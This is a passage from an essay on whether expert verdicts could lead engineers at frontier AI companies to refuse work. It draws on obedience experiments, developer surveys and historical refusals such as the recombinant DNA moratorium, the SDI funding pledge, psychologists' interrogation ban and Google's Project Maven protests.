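That evidence is indirect. Nobody measured what the volunteers felt, and the social psychologists probably knew Milgram's results already, which could have influenced their ratings. Mr. Gino's remarks fit either theory. So do the results of a version in which the experimenter left the room and an ordinary man, secretly an actor, proposed raising the voltage after each mistake. Sixteen of 20 volunteers refused to follow him, which could be because he had no authority or because he had no scientific purpose of his own for them to believe in. When he tried to give the shocks himself, five of the 16 physically intervened, and one of them lifted him out of his chair and threw him across the room.

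The two theories suggest different ways of persuading an engineer. If Milgram is right, she needs to see that she is responsible for what she helps build, and she would learn this from a norm of implication. If Reicher's team is right, she may already feel responsible, but for something she considers good. Many people join frontier AI companies because they believe a careful company should be the one to build powerful AI. Telling them they share responsibility for the project might make them proud of it. A verdict would have to convince them that the project is failing at what they joined to do.

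On that view, it also matters who gives the verdict. The experimenter who said "stop" in Milgram's study was part of the same research and presumably wanted it to succeed. The learner was the victim, so he had an obvious reason to object, and most people ignored him. Staff who believe in their company's mission may similarly discount critics who have always opposed it, but listen to an evaluator or former colleague who shares its aims.

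### Codes, news stories and imaginary shoppers

The experiments with software developers are milder, and mostly test whether people see an ethical problem as relevant to their own work. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals with at least five years' experience. They asked participants to imagine having just become lead developer at a fictional company. They told about half of them that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code and showed them a short version.

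Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations involving matters such as collecting users' data, being honest with a customer and reporting problems. Most were based on questions that developers had posted online. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any of the 11, among either students or professionals. In case some students had skipped the reading, the researchers also looked at only those who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page, and still found no effect.

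The result is weaker than it first appears, because the comparison group had also just read that the company cared about ethics. The experiment therefore tested whether a code adds anything to a general reminder. It also had only about 50 professionals in each group, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points. But if reading a code had a large effect on decisions, the experiment would probably have detected it.

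One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during official tests. Forty-two of the 105 professionals said they would build such software, compared with 12 of the 63 students. The researchers asked afterwards whether anyone had recognised a news story, and 19 students named the scandal. None of those 19 had said they would build the software, while 12 of the other 44 had.

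Knowing about a real disaster may make people refuse, but the researchers did not decide who would know about the Volkswagen scandal, so the contrast could have other causes. Students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway, and some may have been thinking about the $30 billion the scandal cost Volkswagen. The contrast is still useful for anyone designing a verdict, because a panel that describes what a particular product is likely to do gives engineers something closer to the Volkswagen story than to a list of principles.

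Ayoola, Kuutila and colleagues (2024), in *User Personas Improve Social Sustainability*, tested another way of making harm concrete. They asked 79 computer science undergraduates to rank 27 possible features of a facial recognition system for a shopping mall, from "don't implement" to "high priority". Nine features were good for society, such as detecting people in distress so that staff could help them, nine were neutral, and nine were harmful. The harmful ones presumably included the store owner's request to track where shoppers went after leaving the shop.

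One group of students received personas, detailed descriptions of fictional users. A second received a stakeholder map, a diagram of the groups the system would affect. A third received both, and a fourth received neither. Students with personas gave the harmful features significantly lower priority but did not rank the beneficial ones higher. The map had no significant effect.

The researchers had told students to consider any materials they received, so those with personas may have guessed what the experiment was about. But the students with maps had the same instruction, and it didn't change their answers. Imagining a particular person seems to have helped where listing groups did not. Milgram's results show a similar pattern. 16 of 40 volunteers went to 450 volts when the learner sat in the same room, and 12 of 40 did when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate.

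Giving a feature low priority is much easier than refusing to build it, and these students had no manager waiting for the feature. Personas might also be less helpful for AI risks, because it is hard to describe the typical victim of a catastrophe that might affect everyone.

### What Facebook's volunteers did after a scandal

Developers' behaviour outside the laboratory is a better test of whether they will withdraw their labour. In March 2018 a whistleblower revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of millions of Facebook users. Many volunteers contributed to Facebook's open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The projects had no direct part in the scandal, but some volunteers felt implicated. One compared Facebook's software to blood diamonds, because using it helped to subsidise what the company did elsewhere.

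In *Blood diamonds?*, Zheng and Wang (2025) compared 2,147 of these volunteers with 2,147 similar ones who worked on similar projects run by Google, Apple, Amazon or Twitter, using records from January 2016 to May 2019. They measured activity, including code, proposed changes, bug reports and comments. Activity in the two groups followed the same trend before the scandal. If that would otherwise have continued, the comparison group shows what would probably have happened without the scandal. After the scandal, activity on the Facebook projects fell by 14.5% relative to the others.

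Volunteers who were already contributing to more projects at other companies withdrew more. Those who had a larger share of their discussions with other developers on the Facebook project tended to stay. Frontier AI staff have many outside options, which should make leaving easier, but they often also have close ties to their teams.

The activity of the volunteers who stayed rose by 5.4% relative to the comparison group, although the increase faded after about two quarters. Zheng and Wang attribute the increase to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Someone who goes on helping a disgraced company can relieve that discomfort by deciding that the project is especially valuable and working harder on it. In online discussions, some argued that the software belonged more to the community than to Facebook.

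The details support this explanation. Volunteers with no comparable projects elsewhere did not increase their work, perhaps because they could tell themselves they had nowhere else to go. The increase was greatest among those with the most alternatives, who had the most need to justify staying. Zheng and Wang also adjusted for the backlog of unresolved problems, so the increase was not just due to volunteers taking on work left by those who had quit. But the researchers did not measure anyone's discomfort, and the people who stayed may already have been growing more interested in the project.

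If AI staff react in the same way, a verdict could lead some to leave and make some of those who stay more committed, and so harder to persuade next time. At Facebook, the effect on those who stayed was smaller and briefer than the overall fall, so the scandal still reduced the labour going into the projects.

Zheng and Wang excluded Facebook's own staff and studied volunteers, who had no salary to lose. The 14.5% fall they found is therefore probably larger than the same news would cause among employees. An expert verdict on the project itself might have a larger effect, though, because the volunteers were reacting to something a different part of the company had done.

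### What developers say they would refuse

Surveys reach more people but usually record only what respondents say. In 2018 the programmers' website Stack Overflow asked its users whether they would write unethical code. Reichel reports in *The ethical engineer* that 58.5% said no and about 5% said yes. Most of the rest said it depended on what the code was. About 80% thought they had an obligation to consider the ethical implications of their code.

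They were much less willing to accept the blame. Asked who was *most* responsible for code that did something unethical, 57.5% chose senior management and only 19.7% chose the developer who wrote it. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether developers accept a norm of implication, but respondents could choose only one answer. A developer could have chosen senior management while still thinking she shared the responsibility.

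Developers give less principled answers when the question is more specific. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) surveyed 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024 for *A New Digital Divide?*. Over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. The researchers then asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that someone could use to spy on citizens. Seventy-four per cent said they would build it, and 26% said they would refuse or raise the matter with someone more senior.

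The question combines refusing with complaining, so fewer than 26% may have been prepared to refuse. Some of the 74% may have had no objection to the feature, because many security tools that can be used for spying also have legitimate uses. Miklian and Hoelscher did not choose their respondents at random, and they call their results exploratory. Workers at social media and advertising firms were the most willing to build potentially harmful features, and over half of the social media workers said they would do so without much objection. They also reported the most political bias in their companies' products, so a lack of awareness does not seem to explain their willingness.

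Job applications are a better guide than hypothetical questions because they are things students have already done. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. On average, respondents put pay first and ethical concerns last among six factors that might affect their choice of job. Most of the main group, those close to graduating or just out of university, had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

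The survey also identified students whose applications contradicted their concerns, such as those who were concerned about military work but had applied to a company with military contracts. These students saw relevant examples and were asked whether the examples changed anything. Only 55% said they were now less likely to apply. This is a small-scale test of how people respond to damaging information about an employer, and the 55% reported only an intention.

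Many of the others gave reasons Glover would have recognised, such as that somebody else would do the job if they didn't, and would do it worse. Some thought responsibility lay with managers, legislators or the people who used the products. Others said every large company did something objectionable, so being selective was pointless. Canadian students more often said they were desperate for any job, and one would have taken an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness. People with offers from frontier AI companies are not usually in that position.

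Students also thought that others in their field cared less than they did. Thirty per cent were concerned or strongly concerned about their work serving military purposes, but they estimated that only 17% of the field felt the same. Twenty-two per cent reported strong concern about privacy, while 1% thought strong concern was typical. This looks like the pluralistic ignorance that can stop people from refusing together.

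Another possible explanation is that the students' low estimates of everyone else's concern were accurate. They were not paid to take part, and people who complete unpaid surveys tend to be more socially engaged than average, so the respondents may really have cared more than their classmates. A survey of one whole class or company would avoid this problem, and if people were underestimating each other's concern, its results could correct them.

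AI researchers distinguish between kinds of military work. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Baobao Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, respondents overwhelmingly opposed their peers working on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less opposed to other military applications, especially logistics. An expert judgment against a particular weapon would therefore probably persuade more of them than one against "military AI" in general.

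Some developers have concerns but see no way to act on them. Widder, Zhen and colleagues collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents. According to a summary by Abdalla and colleagues, the concerns tended to be about how customers would use the technology, while the engineers mostly had influence over its design. A developer can fix a bug that worries her, but she may be able to stop a sale only by persuading her managers or refusing to work on the product.

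### Why answers and actions differ

People are bad at predicting obedience. Before the results were known, Milgram had psychiatrists read a description of the baseline experiment and estimate how many volunteers would go to 450 volts. According to Haslam and colleagues, the real figure was 500 times higher than the psychiatrists' estimate, which puts the estimate at about one person in 800. Milgram also found that people judging the situation from outside always thought disobedience was right. Many of the volunteers who continued thought so too while they were pressing the switches.

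Refusing was hard partly because the experiment never presented participants with one clear decision. The first shock was 15 volts, and each one after that was slightly stronger than the last. Anyone who stopped at 300 volts had to explain to himself why 285 had been acceptable. AI companies also develop their products in small steps, and an engineer who had no objection to the last model may find it hard to say why the next is different. An outside expert judgment published at a particular moment could help, because it would give her a new reason to stop at that point.

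Politeness also discourages refusal. Milgram's volunteers had promised to help and found it awkward to withdraw. Survey respondents don't have to disappoint a manager or leave colleagues with more work. Survey questions also tend to suggest the answer. Someone asked "Would you write unethical code?" already knows the code is unethical, but a real assignment comes with a customer, a deadline and probably a sensible-sounding purpose. That may be why most Stack Overflow users rejected unethical code while most of the Silicon Valley developers said they would build a feature that could help a government spy on people, although the two surveys questioned different people six years apart.

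Respondents may also not be fully candid. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software practitioners, warns that people may have given socially acceptable answers and that non-disclosure agreements probably kept some from describing their experiences fully. Wanting to look good inflates the number of people who say they would refuse, while confidentiality hides some of the objections and refusals that took place.

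For all these reasons, fewer people will probably refuse than say they would. But surveys can also underestimate refusal, because they question people one at a time. A developer who says she would build the surveillance feature probably assumes her colleagues would too. If two of them walked out, she might join them. In Milgram's baseline experiment, 15 of 40 people refused, and nobody could have predicted from that result that 36 of 40 would refuse after two others had. The 26% in Silicon Valley is therefore a poor forecast of what would happen if a team received the same verdict on the same day and began to discuss it.

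### Testing a verdict on engineers

None of these studies gave engineers an expert panel's verdict on their project and recorded who then refused to work on it. The nearest in subject is Ehret's *Regulation, Responsibility and the Ethics of Developers*, which draws on a survey of 30,000 technology professionals in 48 countries. Among other questions, Ehret examines whether public criticism of AI makes them more willing to scrutinise their own products when no law requires it, and reports associations suggesting that an issue's prominence matters. However, the study concerns attitudes to scrutiny rather than refusal to work, and criticism from the public rather than from an expert panel.

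There is also little reason to assume that expert arguments will change the minds of people who already have a view. Such arguments did little to narrow the disagreement between the two sides in the 2022 forecasting tournament, even though the participants were trying to be accurate.

Researchers could test the effect of verdicts with a simple experiment in which three groups of engineers read a description of a project. The first group would see only the description. The second would also read a panel's verdict against the project, and the third would read the same verdict and learn that all their colleagues had read it. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the verdict persuades people, and comparing the second with the third would show whether it helps them coordinate.

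The groups would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 26% of engineers would refuse without a verdict and 36% with one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

n = 7.84 × (0.26 × 0.74 + 0.36 × 0.64) / 0.10² ≈ 330 people

or about 1,000 in all. McNamara and colleagues had 105 professionals in two groups.

Such an experiment would still only record what people say. To observe real refusals, researchers could hire freelance programmers for a paid task, show some of them an expert verdict against the client's project, and count how many gave up the fee. They could also vary the fee to see how quickly refusals fell as it rose. Even a generous fee would be much less than what frontier AI staff stand to lose, but the results would show whether a verdict can persuade people to give up any money.

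## When expert bodies told scientists and doctors to stop

No experiment has yet tested whether an expert verdict makes engineers give up a fee, but scientists and doctors have faced that choice in practice. Biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974, and physicists refused money for missile defence in 1985. Medical bodies have told psychologists to leave interrogations and doctors to stay away from executions. The atomic bomb is a useful comparison because secrecy prevented outsiders from judging it.

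### The atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the American bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build the weapon first. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its own bomb effort, and he left in December. Historians generally describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could not encourage them to refuse too.

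Others objected later and stayed on the project. On 17 July 1945, the day after the first test, the physicist Leo Szilard and 68 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman against using the bomb (Gronlund 2023, *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*). The petition went through army channels, and Truman probably never saw it.

The closest thing to an expert judgment came from inside the project. In June 1945 a panel of four of its senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly against Japan. Secrecy was probably not the only reason so few people left. The country was at war, and most of the scientists stayed after Germany surrendered, even though the reason many had joined no longer applied.

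### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut and can pass genes to disease-causing bacteria. Scientists at a 1973 conference reported their concerns to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg to lead a committee.

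*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where no such strain already existed. The other was linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The halt would last until researchers had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. For a third kind, joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, the paper asked only that people think carefully first. It also called for an international meeting early the next year.

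The verdict came from inside the field. The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, and they were giving up experiments of their own and asking others to join them. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg had abandoned a tumour virus experiment two years earlier, and was shocked when other scientists requested materials to do almost the same thing. Experts who give something up because of their own verdict have a good claim to be believed, even if they are not independent. The committee also acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile research might never happen.

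No law or formal penalty backed the request. Many scientists protested, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed" and as the first voluntary one in the history of science. Universal compliance is hard to verify, because nobody inspected laboratories and anyone who broke the moratorium had good reason to keep quiet. There is also no count of refusals, because nobody knows how many scientists had planned such experiments. But few laboratories could do the work, and scientists who did it in secret could not have published the results without exposing themselves. The National Institutes of Health also funded much of American biology, and few researchers would have wanted to annoy it.

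The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 Berg and others brought some 150 scientists from several countries, along with lawyers and others, to the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers' summary, recommended that most of the work resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside for the riskier experiments. It also recommended that a few experiments should still not be done. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, so biologists who had complied voluntarily could now lose their funding for breaking the rules.

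Historians disagree about how far conscience motivated the scientists to stop. Susan Wright argues that the organisers confined the discussion to laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the wider ethics of altering organisms. Scientists also had an interest in writing their own rules before politicians wrote stricter ones. If that was their main motive, they gave up a few months of work to keep control of the rest. They did stop, but their example is weak evidence about whether people would give up a line of work for good.

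### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon acquired the nickname Star Wars. Two years later thousands of scientists refused to take its money. They did so before the most thorough independent assessment of the technology appeared:

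| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1983 | The American Physical Society authorises a study of laser and particle-beam weapons |
| February 1985 | The study group first meets |
| May–June 1985 | Cornell physicists start a pledge to refuse SDI money |
| 28 June 1985 | David Parnas resigns from an SDI advisory panel |
| May 1986 | The pledge has 6,500 signatures |
| 23 April 1987 | The American Physical Society releases its study |

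**Parnas's resignation.** David Parnas, a computer scientist, had worked on military software for years. In May 1985 the SDI office invited him to join a panel on the computing that the defence would need, at $1,000 a day, he recalls in *SDI* (Parnas 1988). He resigned within weeks and sent the office eight short essays, later published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas 1985). The essays begin by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. In a traditional machine, a small change in conditions usually causes a small change in behaviour, so engineers can test it at some points and trust it in between. Software has an enormous number of possible states and no such smoothness, so a program may behave quite differently in an untested state than in the tested states closest to it.

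Programmers make software reliable mainly by using it, finding the errors and fixing them. Parnas describes the navy flying programmers out to ships by helicopter, and trucks in Vietnam with debugging notes on their walls. SDI's software would have to pick out warheads among decoys whose characteristics nobody knew in advance, using whichever sensors and computers had survived the attack. But nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and the war would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas concluded that even if the system worked, nobody could ever have good reason to trust it.

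He insisted that his objection was technical and that he had never opposed military research in general. That made him a credible judge, as did his inside knowledge and his willingness to give up paid work. But the other panellists did not resign. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported that his was the first known resignation by a scientist the SDI office had hired, and that some colleagues thought he had been hasty because the panel's job was to explore problems and try to solve them. In December 1985 the remaining members reported that the software was feasible if the office chose a less centralised design.

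Some of Parnas's acquaintances agreed with him but carried on with their work. In the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he said that scientists who knew Reagan's version of SDI was not real told him it was good for their laboratories. They accepted the verdict but did not think it applied to their own conduct. Parnas had expected to lose all his military contracts for speaking out, and was surprised when he did not.

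David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, started the pledge campaign at Cornell. Two physicists at the University of Illinois, John Kogut and Michael Weissman, started a similar one. Signatories promised to "neither solicit nor accept SDI funds". According to the Cornell text, which Physics Today printed, SDI and its political acceptance depended on individual scientists taking part. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told the magazine that every application for money would signal endorsement to Congress, even with a disclaimer. By that reasoning, even scientists who applied for SDI money to do harmless basic research would be endorsing the program.

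Organisers and reporters counted the signatures by department. The Illinois figure below comes from Physics Today, Princeton's from the news report *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*, and Harvard's from The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). The combined figure is Kogut's, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*.

| Department | Signed | Share |
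|---|---|---|
| Princeton physics | 42 of 56 | 75% |
| Illinois physics | 53 of 73 | 73% |
| Princeton mathematics | 25 of 42 | 60% |
| Top 20 US physics departments combined | – | 57% |
| Harvard physics | – | about 33% |

By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, which had majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The published counts let hesitant physicists see how many of their colleagues had already signed.

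Signing was much easier for some people than for others. James Ionson, the SDI office's chief scientist, said that the vast majority of signatories worked in fields irrelevant to the programme. He had an obvious motive for saying so, but a physicist who would never have applied for SDI money lost nothing by refusing it. At Illinois, engineers were less willing to sign, and their work was often closer to what SDI needed. At Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty were interested in SDI contracts. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that one Cornell engineer, J.R. Shealy, saw the programme as a way to pay for his research on growing semiconductor crystals.

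The organisers did not ask staff at government and industrial laboratories to take the pledge. Such staff had little control over where their funding came from, so for some of them the pledge could have amounted to a promise to resign. Instead, a separate group circulated a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. It had more than 2,000 signatures by October 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*. The employees who signed it criticised the programme publicly without committing themselves to give up any work. They were in much the same position as engineers at AI companies, or as the Google staff who objected in 2018 to Project Maven, a military image-analysis contract.

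The boycott did not leave SDI short of researchers, though it may have lowered the quality of those who applied. In the first months of 1986, SDI's university division received 3,000 unsolicited proposals and had money for only a tenth of them.

The American Physical Society's study group came closer than the others to McMahan's idea of an expert court. Its chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Kumar Patel, the inventor of the carbon dioxide laser. The society paid for the study with its own funds and $200,000 from each of two foundations, and took no federal money for it. Because the members had access to secret information, the chairman of the separate review committee could assure readers that nothing hidden from the public would overturn the basic conclusions. Outsiders working from public documents could not have given that assurance.

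That access delayed the report. The group sent what it considered an unclassified text to the SDI office in September 1986, and the office replied that roughly half of it was secret. Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* describes months of rewriting and negotiation, including one censored version that the group refused. The report came out seven months after the group submitted it and more than four years after Reagan's speech.

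Its main finding was that scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work well enough. To protect the whole country, the beams would have to be brighter by several factors of ten. The group did not examine software, interceptor rockets or cost. According to Physics Today, Patel told reporters that the group had not said whether the defence would work, because "we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means".

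The report did not call for anyone to refuse work. It recommended more research, so a scientist could even have used it to justify taking SDI money. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of SDI, commissioned a random survey of 549 members of the society, in which 62% opposed deploying SDI systems and 23% were in favour. But 77% favoured basic laboratory research on them, so signing the pledge meant giving up work that most physicists thought acceptable.

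**What changed.** Kogut said the aim was to slow SDI's growth so that Congress had time to reconsider. A teaching case from the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* makes a similar point, that scientists who merely wanted to avoid the money could have done so in silence. The budget is therefore a fairer test than the number of applicants. Figures from the Congressional Budget Office and the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-08* give this picture, in billions of dollars:

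| Budget year | Requested | Received | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |

Congress refused a growing share of the money requested, but spending still more than doubled in two years. Congress had already cut the 1985 request in 1984, before anyone had signed the pledge. Scribner, in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, attributes the later cuts partly to expert studies and partly to anger in Congress at the administration's new reading of a missile treaty. By Scribner's slightly different figures, Congress cut the 1987 request by 27% before the physicists reported and was likely to cut the next by at least 28%, which is little evidence that their study made a sudden difference.

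There are other reasons to doubt the study's influence. While the group was working, the SDI office shifted its short-term plans from beams to interceptor rockets. Within weeks of the study's release, experts at Los Alamos challenged its conclusions in a 70-page paper (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987, *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study*). *Discursive Choices*, Rebecca Slayton's history of the boycott, treats it as a social movement that challenged the customs of military research at universities. The boycott may have been more successful in that respect. Members of the American Mathematical Society later voted, with 57% in favour, that the society would lend SDI no support (Shulman, *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*).

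### Psychologists and interrogation

After the attacks of September 2001, the American military used psychologists and psychiatrists to advise on interrogating prisoners, including those at Guantánamo Bay. The American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association barred their members from such work in 2006, as Democracy Now! recounts. The Pentagon then said it would rely on psychologists instead. It could do so because a task force of the American Psychological Association had decided in 2005 that psychologists could ethically help with interrogations.

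Dissident psychologists attacked that decision for years. In 2008 the association's members voted to keep psychologists out of prisons that operated outside international law, but its leaders did little to enforce the result. In November 2014 its board asked David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate claims that officials had colluded with the government (Boyd, 2015, *The APA Colluded on Torture. What Now?*).

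Lawyers paid by the American Psychological Association wrote *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015). Their fee would normally be a reason for suspicion, but their conclusions badly damaged the association. They found that a few association officials had worked with the Defense Department to set up the task force and shape its guidelines. The association accepted that there had been collusion, though its press release, *Independent Review Cites Collusion Among APA Individuals and Defense Department Officials*, attributed this to individuals as well as to "organizational failures".

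The review discredited the earlier expert verdict that had allowed psychologists to take part in interrogations, though it contained little new moral argument about the practice. Anyone who had relied on the task force now had reason to think the Defense Department had helped produce the answer it wanted.

The association acted within weeks. Four senior officials resigned, retired early or lost their jobs, as OUPblog notes, and in August its council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national security interrogations. At the end of 2015 the general responsible for Guantánamo withdrew psychologists from much of their work with detainees, and the military gave the new rules as the reason. The ban thus changed what happened at the prison without depending on any psychologist's personal refusal, and there is no reliable count of how many would have left on their own.

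The association can expel members but cannot take away their licences. Its ethics code still matters to psychologists who are not members, because many state licensing boards use it and the military requires its psychologists to hold a state licence. A commander who kept psychologists in interrogations would have been asking them to risk their careers.

The military was also giving up much less than it would have a decade earlier. The worst abuses had ended, and President Obama had restricted interrogators to the methods in the army's manual in 2009. Only about a hundred prisoners remained at Guantánamo. A ban in 2005 might have met far more resistance or prevented far more harm. Some of the people Hoffman criticised reject his account, and five sued for defamation.

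### Doctors and executions

Lethal injection looks like a medical procedure and takes some medical skill, since someone has to find a vein and judge whether the prisoner is unconscious before the painful drugs go in. Under the American Medical Association's code, doctors must not take part, but their opinion of the death penalty is a matter for their own conscience. A doctor can therefore support executions and still accept the code, because the rule is against doctors using their skills to kill.

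The rule had its clearest effect in California. In February 2006 a federal judge told the state it could execute Michael Morales with its usual drugs only if an expert in anaesthesia made sure he was unconscious. Two anaesthesiologists agreed, then withdrew hours before the execution when they learned they might have to step in if he woke up. The state postponed the execution and has not executed anyone since. The two refusals started that delay, but later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium in 2019 prolonged it.

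A judge in Missouri also required an anaesthesiologist for executions in 2006, and the state wrote to nearly 300 without finding one who would take part. An appeals court then ruled that the constitution did not require one, and executions resumed in 2009. The US Supreme Court had meanwhile approved Kentucky's procedure, in which a technician trained to draw blood and an emergency medical worker inserted the needles.

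The American Board of Anesthesiology did not add a serious penalty until 2010, when it announced that anaesthesiologists who took part in lethal injections could lose their board certification, which many hospitals require. The anaesthesiologists in California and Missouri had refused four years earlier, so this threat cannot explain their decisions. There is no well-known case of the board carrying it out. Perhaps the threat has deterred everyone, but many states keep the names of execution staff secret, so the board might never learn of a violation.

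States carried out 52 executions in 2009, 46 in 2010 and 43 in 2011. The numbers had been falling for a decade, so the small drop after the board's announcement is no evidence that it worked. Hospira caused more disruption when it stopped producing the anaesthetic that most states used in January 2011. It was the only American maker of the drug, which made it harder to replace than a doctor, and several states had to delay executions until they found another drug.

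Some doctors have always been willing to help with executions. Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer, interviewed several for a 2006 article. One had agreed only to watch the heart monitor, but ended up helping staff who could not find a vein. Like Milgram's volunteers, he had moved in small steps. He could also tell himself that the prisoner would suffer more without him, an argument close to the one George the chemist heard.

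State law can also override a profession's objections. North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline doctors who took part in executions, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the board could not do so because the law required a doctor to be present.

### Why some requests worked better than others

The four cases differ in what the experts asked for, who could punish people for ignoring them, who else could do the work and whether anyone could check:

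| Case | Request | Possible penalty | Substitutes | Could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment, until a review | Loss of funding or reputation | Few laboratories | Mostly, through publications |
| SDI | All SDI money, with no end date | None | Ten proposals per grant | Signatures were public |
| Interrogation | All national security interrogations | Loss of licence, indirectly | Few, as psychiatrists had already withdrawn | Yes, at a known prison |
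| Executions | Any part in an execution | Loss of certification | Technicians, nurses, willing doctors | Rarely |

Whether the work stopped seems to have depended more on the availability of substitutes than on the severity of the penalty. A profession that controls its own membership still cannot stop an employer from hiring outside it. Anaesthesiologists faced the clearest threat of the four groups, but states found other people to do the work. Biologists faced no formal penalty and stopped, and hardly anyone else could have done their experiments. When psychiatrists alone withdrew from interrogations in 2006, the Pentagon switched to psychologists. The later ban mattered more because it closed that option.

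A temporary request is also easier to accept. Berg's committee asked biologists to wait a few months for a planned meeting, so those who thought the danger was exaggerated could agree without conceding that they were wrong. The SDI pledge had no end date. Biologists also knew exactly which experiments to postpone, whereas an SDI grant might fund almost any kind of research, including Shealy's work on crystals.

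Public commitments help people coordinate, but they can give a false impression of how much work has stopped. The SDI organisers had 6,500 signatures but did not know how many signatories would otherwise have applied for a grant. The biologists had no list of names, but a forbidden experiment would probably have been discovered when someone tried to publish it.

Four cases are too few to show how much each of these conditions matters, particularly since the biologists had most of the advantages at once. Another of their advantages was that no powerful customer was waiting for their results. In the other three cases, a government wanted the work done and had the money or legal power to look for other people to do it. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because few people remember a professional body whose advice everyone ignored.

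Berg's committee avoided a problem that troubles engineers who think about resigning, which is that someone else will do the work anyway. If one biologist had stopped alone, a rival would have run the experiment instead. But the committee asked every laboratory to stop at the same time, and nearly everyone able to do the work was listening, so "someone else will do it" was no longer a good reason to carry on. Engineers at a single AI company would still have that reason if they accepted a verdict against their company alone. It would be much weaker if the same request, limited to a particular kind of training run and a fixed period, reached the staff of every company capable of such a run.

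## Refusals over weapons and surveillance in technology companies

Google staff have twice tried to stop the company from supplying AI to the American military, largely succeeding in 2018 and failing in 2026. In both cases, and in a dispute at Amazon between them, staff objected mainly that the work was unjust. Outside experts did little to start these protests but did more to support people who had already objected.

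### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone footage for human analysts. Google signed its contract in September 2017, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Most staff outside the cloud division did not hear about it until the following February. Diane Greene, who ran that division, told them the contract was worth $9 million. BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that Google had expected $15 million, growing to as much as $250 million. It also reports that Greene later admitted she had not always had accurate information.

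Early in 2018, nine engineers in Greene's division refused to build an "air gap", which physically isolates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for secret military work, including parts of JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. One of BNN Bloomberg's sources said that Google's top technical executive agreed to postpone the feature, and another said that the engineers got it scaled back. The feature was not technically difficult, so Google could have found other people to build it. But colleagues celebrated the "Group of Nine", and current and former employees said their refusal set off the larger protests. In Granovetter's terms, the nine had low thresholds, and their refusal gave more cautious colleagues an example to follow.

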